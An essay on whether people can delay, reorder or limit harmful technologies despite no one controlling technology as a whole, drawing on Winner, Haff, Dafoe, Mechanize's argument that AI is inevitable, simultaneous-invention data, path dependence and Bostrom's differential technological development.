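# Steering harmful technologies when no one controls technology as a whole

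## What it means that no one controls technology

Technological change is the process by which people invent, adopt, improve and abandon tools, machines and methods. Firms, laboratories, armies, governments and households each make a small share of the decisions, but no person, state or institution controls the whole process or could stop a line of research everywhere at once. A country or company that gives up a useful technology on its own often loses ground to rivals that keep it.

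People can sometimes prevent a harmful technology or limit its spread even though no one controls technology as a whole, because somebody usually decides about each part of it, such as a particular pesticide, missile or car engine. A legislature can ban a chemical, a research funder can pay for a substitute, and a few manufacturers can agree on a safer design. Similarly, nobody directs a national economy, but a tax on cigarettes still changes how many people smoke. The useful questions are therefore which parts people can influence, by what means, and with what drawbacks.

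Steering a technology means deliberately changing when it arrives, whether it comes before or after other technologies, what form it takes, or how widely people use it. A parent who gives a child a smartphone at fourteen instead of eleven changes the timing. A household that fits a smoke alarm before it lights its first wood stove sets the order. Putting a child-resistant cap on a bottle of pills changes its form, and requiring a prescription for antibiotics limits how widely people use them. People make these everyday changes without controlling smartphones, stoves or antibiotics, let alone technology as a whole.

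The four can come apart, which matters when one of them is out of reach. A government that cannot prevent a technology for ever may still delay it by ten years, and ten years may be enough for a defence to arrive first. (Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so as to get that order, goes by the name of differential technology development.)

### Autonomous technology

The worry that technology has escaped its makers is about two centuries old. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner finds it in Thomas Carlyle, Henry Adams, George Orwell and many others, including working scientists. He uses "autonomous technology" as a label for any view that technology has slipped out of human control. The word "autonomous" comes from moral philosophy, where it describes a will that follows laws it gives itself. If technology is autonomous in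 that sense, it is not governed by human will, which is a law from outside it.

Winner took the notion most directly from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote about *la technique*. Ellul defined this as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity, which covers far more than machines and includes filing systems and training methods. He argued that new techniques increasingly arise from combinations of earlier ones, and that people contribute less and less. He concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

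Taken literally, the idea that no one controls technology is strange, as Winner admits, because machines have no will. The obvious reply, which he calls voluntarist, is that someone is behind every step. James Watt and the Du Ponts had their own ideas and interests, and governments choose what to encourage through laws, investments and subsidies. Winner grants that this sounds like common sense, but he objects that the scholars who say it also describe industrialisation, often in the same book, as a process with its own momentum that sweeps away older ways of life and cannot reverse. Some try to combine the two views by holding that people choose freely within limits that the process sets. Ellul's camp answers that this kind of freedom extends only to the next step in a direction already given.

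Ellul was less of a fatalist than his reputation suggests. He warned his American readers that things would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together and assert themselves. That caveat changes the claim from one about what is possible to one about how people behave. Much of the literature switches between the two. A single successful case of steering counts against the claim that people cannot direct technology, whereas the claim that they have stopped trying could be true today and false in twenty years.

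Winner's position is easier to defend than either. UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of university lecture notes on his work, summarizes it in terms close to the premise above, saying that people perhaps control individual developments but not innovation as a whole. He describes much of modern change as technological drift, an accumulation of consequences that nobody intended or foresaw and that people merely adapt to.

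People are still responsible for their part in technology even though no one controls the whole, and talk of uncontrolled technology can obscure this. The economist Seymour Melman, writing about the American military, objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that blaming the weapons distracts from the officials who make the decisions. Winner accepts that this sort of criticism makes a great deal of sense. He also gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who used runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the regime he had served.

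### The technosphere

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, tried to give the idea a physical basis. Peter Haff, a physicist by training who became a professor of geology and engineering at Duke University, groups the world's power grids, roads, factories, farms, financial networks, governments and religious institutions into one system, the technosphere, which includes people as parts. In an interview published by the Haus der Kulturen der Welt in Berlin, he said that the whole system is basically civilisation.

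Haff describes this system as finding fuel, mostly fossil, and burning it to keep itself and its parts going. He estimates that the human population was perhaps 10 million before technology and is now approaching 10 billion, so roughly 999 of every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. For most of them, leaving those systems would mean giving up food and clean water.

He then proposes six rules about how large systems relate to their small parts. A very large system cannot act directly on one person (the rule of inaccessibility), and a person can deal directly only with things of roughly human size, such as a phone, a salesman or a utility bill (reciprocity). Most people must do some work that keeps the system running (performance), and the system must maintain conditions in which they can live and do that work (provision). The argument about control depends on the other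 two rules.

The rule of impotence holds that most people cannot significantly influence a large system. Haff's reason is that a system that changed with every individual's behaviour would soon stop functioning. For example, a tax office that changed its policy after each complaint could not collect taxes.

The rule of control is Haff's name for a result from systems theory, the law of requisite variety. If N different disturbances can upset a system, its controller needs at least N effective responses to keep it in the desired state. An operator with seven remedies for a machine that can fail in ten ways will eventually meet a fault he cannot fix. Engineers avoid this problem by simplifying the machine. A captain can control a warship because its designers suppressed as many unwanted behaviours as they could think of and gave the captain clear lines of command. Nobody designed the technosphere,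 let alone simplified it in this way, so no one can control it as a captain controls a ship.

This rules out less than it first appears to. Haff says that autonomy does not mean that humans have no influence, only that the system tends to resist attempts to compromise its function. He allows for leaders, including ones hostile to the system such as Gandhi and Mandela, whose actions spread through a network much as a few sagging power lines in Ohio cut off power to 50 million people in 2003. He adds that a would-be leader cannot create such tight connections on demand, and that they tend to appear under some large pressure, such as widespread repression. Although the rule of control means that no one can command the whole technosphere, people can command parts of it, such as the warship, if someone has made those parts simple enough.

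Haff's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of the technosphere, which includes governments, bureaucracies and campaigning organisations. This leaves nothing outside the technosphere that could control it. "No one controls technology" then means something close to "no one controls civilisation", and few people ever thought that anyone controlled civilisation.

### The reply from collective agency

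Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, accept a fair amount of this. They study the planet's climate, ecosystems and societies as one coupled system, and they agree that individuals hardly affect large technological systems directly. They also concede that technologies can become locked in, meaning that early adoption has made one version costly to abandon. For example, owners of fossil fuel plants want to recover what they spent, and a rapid switch to renewables would make those investments worthless.

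They dispute that what is true of individuals is true of everybody. They no longer count governments and other social institutions as part of the technosphere, and ask what these institutions can do to the technology. They use the term "macro-agency" for the ability of large social structures to govern and transform large technological ones. This ability arises from networks of individuals and has no independent will behind it. It is also slow, because institutions have their own habits and rules. As evidence, they cite the global ban on CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer) and Germany's exit from nuclear power.

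The CFC ban was worldwide, so it shows that steering can work at planetary scale. Germany's exit from nuclear power is a much weaker result, because it shows only that one state can limit how much a technology is used within its borders, and other countries went on running reactors. Neither case bears on the narrower claim that nobody directs the technosphere as a whole, and Donges and colleagues do not really need to deny it.

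They also argue, less convincingly, that if Haff were right, international goals for sustainable development would be futile, so his concept is incompatible with that project. That may be so, but an unwelcome consequence doesn't show that he is wrong. Haff (2023) gives roughly this answer in *Technosphere*, where he says that physical necessity sets the limits within which humane principles can operate, whatever people would prefer. He still calls the technosphere autonomous, by which he now means largely beyond human control, and he asks people to give up the idea of controlling it while it innovates. Yet he also suggests a short-run compromise in which growth in energy use goes into areas such as medicine and carbon capture, where it seems compatible with human well-being. Directing growth in this way is a form of steering, which suggests that the two sides disagree less than their vocabulary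 implies.

Scholars who study waste made a more political complaint, applying Melman's point to their own subject. Discard Studies' *Anthropocene Adjustments* (2016) argues that Haff treats labour and its products as a kind of metabolism, which leaves out politics and hides the violence bound up with waste.

### Competition as the engine

Haff explains why a large system is hard for its parts to control. He says less about why rival societies' separate decisions so often push in the same direction. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a mechanism for this, which he calls military–economic adaptationism.

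Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. Dafoe treats it as a family of claims that differ in how much they stress technology's independence and its power over society. Someone can believe in that power without believing in the independence. For example, they might think that engineers could have developed the car in many ways, but that cars, once common, remade the towns around them. The usual opponents of determinism are constructivists, who hold that the interests and ideas of social groups decide which technologies succeed and what they become.

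The mechanism itself goes like this:

1. Many designs are possible at any time. Societies differ in which ones they take up, and in the laws, factories and armies they organise around them.
2. Societies compete for security, territory and markets, and some combinations of technology and organisation bring more wealth or military strength than others.
3. A society with a weaker combination can lose, by conquest or by slow decline, or it can imitate its stronger rivals. Either way the weaker combination becomes rarer.
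4. Over many rounds the survivors come to resemble one another in whatever affects power and wealth, though nobody planned the resemblance and plenty of people may have resisted it.

Winner quotes a similar observation by the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who wrote that technical science made certain nations dominant and that other nations, with no tradition of it, then had to take it up as well. Winner also mentions nineteenth-century China, where people actively opposed modern technology. Where such opposition existed, he writes, development had to wait until a colonial power had broken it or an internal upheaval had brought in more willing leaders. Voluntarists cite this kind of history as proof that societies choose. It is equally good proof that competition punishes some choices, and both readings seem right.

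Dafoe treats this as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which some force selects among the variants that people produce. Military and economic rivalry is one such force, and consumers' tastes, professional habits or the law could be others. Constructivist accounts are then also special cases of the theory.

Rivalry selects only for the features of a technology that affect who wins. Giving up a decisive weapon would make a country easier to invade, but changing the gas it uses to cool food does not, which may be part of why a worldwide ban on CFCs was possible. There should therefore be the most room for steering where a technology adds little to a country's power, or where a substitute adds as much.

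The mechanism needs to be applied carefully, because it is easy to assume that the winner of a war won because of its weapons. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into deterministic explanations without noticing, although their attention to tactics, strategy and leadership sometimes protects them. Better technology does not win every war, but Dafoe's mechanism requires only that it help often enough for weaker arrangements to become rarer over many contests.

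### Does scale settle the quarrel?

Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, the most prominent of which is scale. Over centuries and across the whole world, the accidents of particular inventors and ministries average out, and the effect of competition becomes visible. Within one firm or one decade, competition leaves more room for people's choices to affect the outcome. Haff's picture is similar, since someone who studies motorway traffic as a density has already averaged out each driver's decisions.

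Some evidence fits the idea that no one controls technology. World3, the computer model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, represents population, capital, farming, resources and pollution as a deterministic system with no planner. Donges and colleagues remark that it has reproduced the actual course of these quantities since the early 1970s remarkably well. A model at that scale can apparently leave out deliberate choice and lose little accuracy. But the good fit doesn't explain why choice made so little difference. Perhaps nobody could have changed the trends, or perhaps nobody tried hard enough, as Ellul's caveat would suggest.

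Scale does not always predict how much choice people have. The CFC ban was global and has lasted for decades, so a simple reading would place it where determinism should hold, yet governments chose it. Conversely, a single firm in a cut-throat market may have almost no choice about adopting a cheaper process this year. The underlying factor seems to be how strongly rivals punish deviation. Scale is a rough proxy for this, since competition has more time to work over long periods. If rivals agree to hold back, the pressure can ease at any scale.

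The two views can therefore be partly reconciled, and neither side has to be wrong about everything. Even if the determinists are right about the long run, people can still do a lot to steer technology. A tendency can win out over two centuries even if people delay a technology by thirty years or change the order in which technologies arrive, and most people alive during those thirty years would care about the difference.

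### A two-state arms race

A small table shows the pressure that drives Dafoe's mechanism. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, with higher numbers being better.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by refraining and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and because the table is symmetrical, the same holds for B. Both build and get 2 each, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both refrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone does not help, since a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by building.

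Nothing fixes these numbers for ever, though, and the result depends on them. What would change it?

Warning governments about the dangers of an arms race does little by itself to stop it. Suppose both governments learn that a race is more dangerous than they had thought, so each now values the outcome in which both build at 1 instead of 2. Each still builds, because 1 is better than the 0 it would get by facing the rival's weapon unarmed. The warning changes their choices only if racing looks even worse than that. Even then, the stable outcome is that one state builds and the other does not.

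A penalty does more. Let p be the cost that trading partners or treaty members impose on any state that builds. Building now yields 4 − p against a rival that refrains and 2 − p against one that builds. If p is below 1, nothing changes. If p is above 2, refraining is better whatever the other side does. In between, each state does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable and expectations decide which one occurs. Say that A thinks B will refrain with probability q. On average refraining is worth 3q to A, and building is worth

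(4 − p)q + (2 − p)(1 − q) = 2 − p + 2q.

A therefore refrains when q is greater than 2 − p. With a penalty of 1.5, A must think B is more likely than not to refrain. With a penalty of 1.2, A must be more than 80% sure. Inspections can make up for a weak penalty by raising each side's confidence that the other will refrain. But if p is below 1, even certainty is not enough.

A defence against the weapon changes other cells of the table, those where only one state builds. If it raises the unarmed state's payoff from 0 to 2.5 and cuts the lone builder's from 4 to 2.5, each state does better by refraining, whether the other refrains (3 against 2.5) or builds (2.5 against 2), even without a treaty. If the defence only protects the victim and the lone builder still gets 4, one state builds and the other does better by refraining.

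Restraint can also last if the two states face the same choice every year. Suppose each refrains until the other builds, and then builds every year after that. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 every later year, instead of 3 every year. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if each state values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. All of this treats a state as a single mind with known preferences, which no government is. The yearly version also assumes that each side notices promptly when the other builds, and that the first use of the weapon does not decide the contest.

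## Whether the path of a single technology is already fixed

Someone who accepts that people make decisions about each part of technology may still doubt that those decisions change much. If a machine will appear anyway, at about the same time and in about the same form, a company that refuses to build it only changes who builds it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most forceful recent case for this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They write that people will end up with much the same technologies whatever anyone chooses now, and that these won't arrive in a very different order or manner. They compare this to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. Their company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because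 engineers who think full automation is coming regardless have less reason to refuse a job that brings it about, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for one. That interest is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

Most of the evidence is historical. Inventors who have never heard of one another often produce the same invention at nearly the same time, and civilizations that had no contact with one another developed many of the same technologies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that people find it soon after they have the means to.

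They then turn to technologies that people seem to have refused. Nuclear power was easy to restrict, they argue, because coal, oil, gas and dams do much the same job at a similar price. They think restriction fails when a technology has no adequate substitute. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Human cloning seems to be an exception, which they explain by arguing that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology that offers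 a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, but cannot give it up altogether.

This conclusion is much weaker than the essay's early claim about the order in which technologies arrive. If governments can delay one technology by twenty years without delaying related ones, some of those will arrive first. Barnett and colleagues therefore concede, perhaps unintentionally, that the order is only partly fixed.

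### Counting simultaneous inventions

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design the same day. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly infers from such cases that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable.

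Sociologists have collected examples of multiple discovery for about a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 in 1922, taken largely from histories of science and invention. According to the website Heleo, they said that further research could extend it considerably. They thought of an invention as mostly a combination of things a culture already has, so a culture with boats and steam engines will sooner or later have steamboats. Robert Merton, who examined about 260 cases in 1961, went further and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He suggested that many of those would have been multiples if a second scientist had not seen the first one's paper and stopped work.

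Merton is probably right that this happens. But his suggestion makes the theory hard to test, because discoveries made twice support it and those made only once don't count against it.

The lists have a simpler problem too, which is that they have no denominator. Ogburn and Thomas looked for multiples and found them, which shows that multiples exist and says nothing about how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathers studies that start from a whole population of ideas and ask how many of them occurred to more than one person. The writer Brian Potter did something similar for famous inventions in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

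| Population | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Current projects of 1,947 scientists who answered a survey in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| Successful US patent applications, 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |
| US patents that someone reinvents within ten years | at most about 8% |
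| About 190 major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |

The 0.02% comes from disputes under an unusual American law that, until 2013, gave a patent to whoever had invented something first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a special proceeding. It decided only 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications.

Potter began with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. The 38% covers the 72 cases in which at least two people succeeded or nearly did. Including serious failed attempts and workable descriptions, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor that nobody could yet build, raises the number to 105, or 55%. Potter tried to leave out copying. Thomas Hancock, for example, apparently began work on vulcanised rubber only after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Many of these decisions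 were judgement calls, as Potter says.

Importance explains much of the gap between 3% and 38%, because more people work on a problem when they can see that the solution will be valuable. In the protein data, structures that two teams solved independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley makes the strong claim that almost all significant technologies have several near-simultaneous inventors, and that the exceptions are often accidents. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust but whose branches and twigs are not. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes some of these inventions and still has a high rate of multiples, but he did not separate them from the others.

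Famous inventions are a very poor sample for judging technology in general, but a fairly good one for judging the few technologies that governments most want to control.

### What a second inventor shows

When a rival inventor is close behind, stopping the first one delays the technology only a little. If Bell had given up on the telephone in 1875, Gray would presumably have introduced his own.

Suppose an important idea has a constant 10% chance each year of being found by someone other than its original inventor. The average wait is then ten years, and the chance that nobody finds it in twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For an ordinary idea with a yearly chance of 2.5%, the average wait is forty years, and the chance that nobody finds it in twenty is about 60%. A ban or funding cut that halves the 10% chance to 5% doubles the average wait to twenty years. Discouraging half the potential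 inventors can therefore delay an important technology by a decade, although stopping only one does little. The yearly chance probably changes over time, though, since later discoveries can make an idea easier to reach or less interesting.

The First World War and the Cold War also provide natural experiments. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely stopped reading each other's work. Clancy describes a study which found that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated mathematicians for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. If ideas were bound to appear at a certain time, both sides should have kept finding the same ones.

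Barnett and colleagues also say that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before Charles Townes thought of combining them, according to the historian Joan Bromberg, whom Potter cites in a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

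The existence of a second inventor is even weaker evidence that a technology's form was fixed. Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval built a steam turbine in 1882 and Charles Parsons built a different type in 1884, but a list of inventions made independently by more than one person counts the two turbines as one invention. Louis Daguerre and Henry Talbot both invented photography, but Daguerre's method made a single picture on a metal plate, whereas Talbot's made a paper negative from which anyone could print copies.

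Evidence that technologies converge is least informative about how they are used. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less convenient for them than for Europeans with an alphabet. The forum writer senyakk discusses this case in *human agency at stake* and accepts that technologies converge in the long run, but thinks people can still decide where a technology is adopted, how fast, and for whose benefit.

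Finally, most simultaneous inventors had learned from the same books. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) asks whether other cultures would have developed the light bulb if the West had never discovered electricity, and his answer is basically no. He thinks the usual question, whether we would have had it without Edison, is the wrong one. He distinguishes three points at which history could have gone differently. People may never acquire the necessary knowledge of nature, may have it but never turn it into a technique, or may have the technique but not adopt it. Simultaneous invention within one scientific community is evidence mainly about the second point, whether people who have the knowledge turn it into a technique.

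### Civilizations that never met

Societies that had no contact with each other are a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish belonged to populations that had been separated for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both had irrigation, street grids around public squares, a concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and professional armies. They add that distant civilizations independently developed metalworking, the wheel, writing and the bureaucratic state.

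This is evidence of convergence, and for farming and cities it is hard to dismiss. But the sample is small. The societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa had been copying one another for millennia, so they are closer to one independent case than to several. Spain, for example, got the zero from Arab scholars, who got it from India. The list also leaves out differences, such as Spain's ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked and which made the Spanish invasion of 1519 possible.

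The best-known reply uses the example of the wheel. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them over sixty miles long, and travelled them on foot. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of draught animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. Perhaps wheelbarrows were not worth the trouble on steep or muddy ground, in which case the Aztecs and the Spanish each had an efficient solution for different conditions. Either way, the toys are a difficulty for both sides, because they show that separate peoples did converge on the idea of a wheel and that having an idea does not settle what people do with it.

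Drago's other cases concern technologies that people lost or never needed. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas did without states. Drago suggests that these societies lacked the kind of competition that produces states, which fits the idea that rivalry removes alternatives, as in Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism.

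*No True Scotland*, by the researcher Matthijs Maas, answers an objection a determinist might make, that premodern cases don't count because those societies were not really technological. If "civilization" means a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilizations have them by definition. Cahokia, in North America, was a large hierarchical society without writing. Surviving remains are also a biased sample. In the second century AD, for example, the Kushan Empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet high near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

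Another way to exclude premodern societies is to count only those that helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Maas objects that historians disagree about its causes. If cheap coal was decisive, mining techniques matter most, but if the exchange of ideas was decisive, the printing press matters most. He would include all the cases and then debate how much weight each deserves. He also grants that recent societies resemble ours more and can teach us more. This matters because a modern state that ignored the wheel would face rivals that the Maya did not.

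### Whether the claim can be tested

Drago objects that no evidence could refute Mechanize's determinism. A determinist can say that a society lacking some technology will get it eventually, as Mexico City eventually got cars, and that a technology people have refused for good never offered a decisive advantage.

The complaint is only partly fair. The claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order is testable, and the Mexican wheel and the Greek calculator count against it. The fallback claim about decisive advantages also has some testable content, because Barnett and colleagues define a decisive advantage as one that is large and quick and has no close substitute. Nuclear weapons are the true test by that standard, and they note that many countries built them. They don't set a deadline, though. They say that one generation without cloning tells us relatively little,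 but not whether three would change their minds. A testable version would fix in advance how large an advantage has to be and how long people would have to refuse it before the claim counted as false.

Critics of determinism have the same difficulty. Drago counts the Apollo programme and the present AI industry as technologies that people chose to bring forward. He may be right, but a success that followed a decision does not show what would have happened without that decision. He also has a commercial interest, having co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. Maas has compiled about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, many of which he says need further investigation. The list shows that restraint happens but, like Ogburn and Thomas's, not how common such cases are.

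Past failures to restrain technologies also happened when states coordinated badly. Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He thinks the trend is in that direction, which is debatable. His objection holds even if he is wrong about the trend, because past failures are poor evidence of what states could stop if they coordinated well.

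Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between the two camps. He suspects that major technologies will tend to appear eventually in some form, but that policy can greatly affect their timing, order and details. One of his reasons is that some inventions get an early lead by chance and then keep it.

### How an early lead lasts

In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur explained such leads through increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Engineers improve it with practice, factories make it more cheaply, and other firms build products to go with it.

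A simple urn model illustrates why timing matters so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for two rival versions of a technology. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each draw represents a buyer who copies an earlier buyer. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely.

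Now add one red ball before the first draw, so that there are two red and one blue. The next ball is red with probability 2/3, which raises red's share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 2/4. On average the share after the draw is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 2/4 = 2/3,

the same as before it. This holds at every later draw too, so the expected final share is always the share at the start. One extra ball has moved it from 1/2 to 2/3.

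If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one extra red ball raises the expected final share of red only from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%. Raising it to 2/3 at that stage would take 50 extra red balls.

In this urn both colours usually survive. Arthur also had a model in which one technology takes the whole market. Suppose half of all customers value product A at 10 and product B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. They arrive in random order, and each earlier sale of a product adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Once A has sold 21 more units than B, its lead adds 2.1 to its relative value, so even customers who prefer B buy A, and nobody buys B from then on. Chance alone will sooner or later give one product such a lead. If A is 21 sales ahead, a subsidy on B of just over 0.1 would win back the customers who prefer it. If A is 200 sales ahead, the subsidy would have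 to be more than 18.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, described a similar process in terms of organisations. He argued that society shapes a young technological system more than the system shapes society, and that the balance shifts towards the system as it grows. He called this technological momentum. The German chemical firm BASF, for example, learned to make ammonia at high pressure before and during the First World War. It came out of the war with engineers and equipment suited to high-pressure chemistry, and used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. Hughes did not think momentum was unstoppable. Expensive petrol and new pollution rules changed American car-making in the 1970s, even though the industry was already enormous.

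A design that is now used everywhere may have been the only efficient one, but it could equally have beaten alternatives that might have won. Someone who arrives after those alternatives have disappeared may easily overlook the second possibility.

### The light-water reactor

Robin Cowan applied Arthur's theory to nuclear power in 1990. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s, Canada was developing serious rivals that used heavy water, and Britain and France had others that used graphite and gas.

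The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and funded light-water designs. Compactness matters much less in a power station on land, but when American utilities began to order reactors, Westinghouse and General Electric had years of experience with light water. The US government also helped to promote it in Europe, and France dropped its own gas-and-graphite design in 1969. Cowan concluded that light water had become entrenched before competing designs were ready, even though many thought it inferior.

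The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors had a large effect because few reactors of any kind had been built. The same choice in 1980 would have changed little. The lock-in to light water was never complete, since Canada kept its heavy-water reactors.

Light water may not have been the worse design. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with bad technologies. They had already disputed the story, which the economic historian Paul David made famous, that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard. (David replied to such objections in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*.) They accepted that small early events can decide which design wins, but considered this a failure only if a better choice was available and people could have known it was better at the time. In that case, they argued, someone could profit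 by correcting the mistake, for instance by giving early buyers of the better product a discount.

A modified urn illustrates what they mean. Each red draw adds two balls, because red is the better technology, and each blue draw adds only one. Red's share now approaches 100% whatever the urn held at the start. If blue begins with 100 balls and red with 10, red will typically need more than a thousand draws to catch up. So a lasting advantage in quality can overcome a head start, though a larger head start takes longer to overcome. In Arthur's model of customers, the better technology may never catch up, because no buyer is willing to go first.

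The reactor evidence fits both accounts. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors were badly delayed. Construction of Dungeness B began in the 1960s, but the station did not supply electricity until 1983. Liebowitz and Margolis could take this as a sign that light water was the better design. Cowan could answer that nobody had built enough gas-cooled reactors to become good at building them. It is hard to see what would settle the matter, because we cannot observe a history in which the Navy chose differently.

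Their objection is about waste, though, and doesn't refute the claim that a different design could have won. It also depends on somebody profiting from the better choice, which often doesn't happen with harmful technologies. If one reactor costs slightly more but is much less likely to contaminate the next town, most of the benefit goes to the town rather than to the reactor's buyer.

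## Why the order of arrival matters even if everything is eventually invented

The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that nobody can give up a very valuable technology for good. A town that buys a fire engine thirty years before it installs gas lighting will lose fewer houses than one that buys it thirty years after, even though both end up with the same equipment.

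### The technology completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea that everything eventually gets invented a precise form in his technology completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives examples of long waits. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight with an airscrew, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. These examples do little to support the conjecture because, like Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions, they include only cases that fit, with no count of those that don't.

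The conjecture also has limits. It wouldn't apply if a war ended research for good, and it covers capabilities, not particular machines. Making electricity from uranium is a basic capability, and light-water and heavy-water reactors are two ways to get it, so a permanent lock-in to one design wouldn't count against the conjecture. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. He doesn't think this matters, because the question is whether an advanced civilization could get a capability when someone wanted it. On that reading, a civilization that knows how to build a terrible weapon but never builds one has still fulfilled the conjecture.

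Like Mechanize's determinism, the conjecture sets no deadline, and it leaves the order of arrival completely open.

Sandberg's best reason for believing that more or less everything will eventually be invented is the number of potential inventors. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. With enough independent laboratories, at least one will probably wrongly judge a harmful technology worth having. Sandberg finds this alarming. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants, but nothing guaranteed that they would, and some future weapon of similar power might need neither.

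### From bans to timing

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thinks it is probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, he expects someone to evade any ban on a technology that doesn't need rare materials or large factories. The harm from evasion depends on the technology. A few factories that secretly make ozone-destroying chemicals do limited damage, but a single release of tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

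Bostrom argues that people can still affect how fast various technologies develop, and potentially the order in which they arrive. He calls for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. In biology, for example, he wants vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come early, and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

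This makes bans that some people evade more useful than Bostrom's opening suggests, because they still slow a technology's development. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares such bans to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He adds that opposition to nuclear power seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, even though no law banned them.

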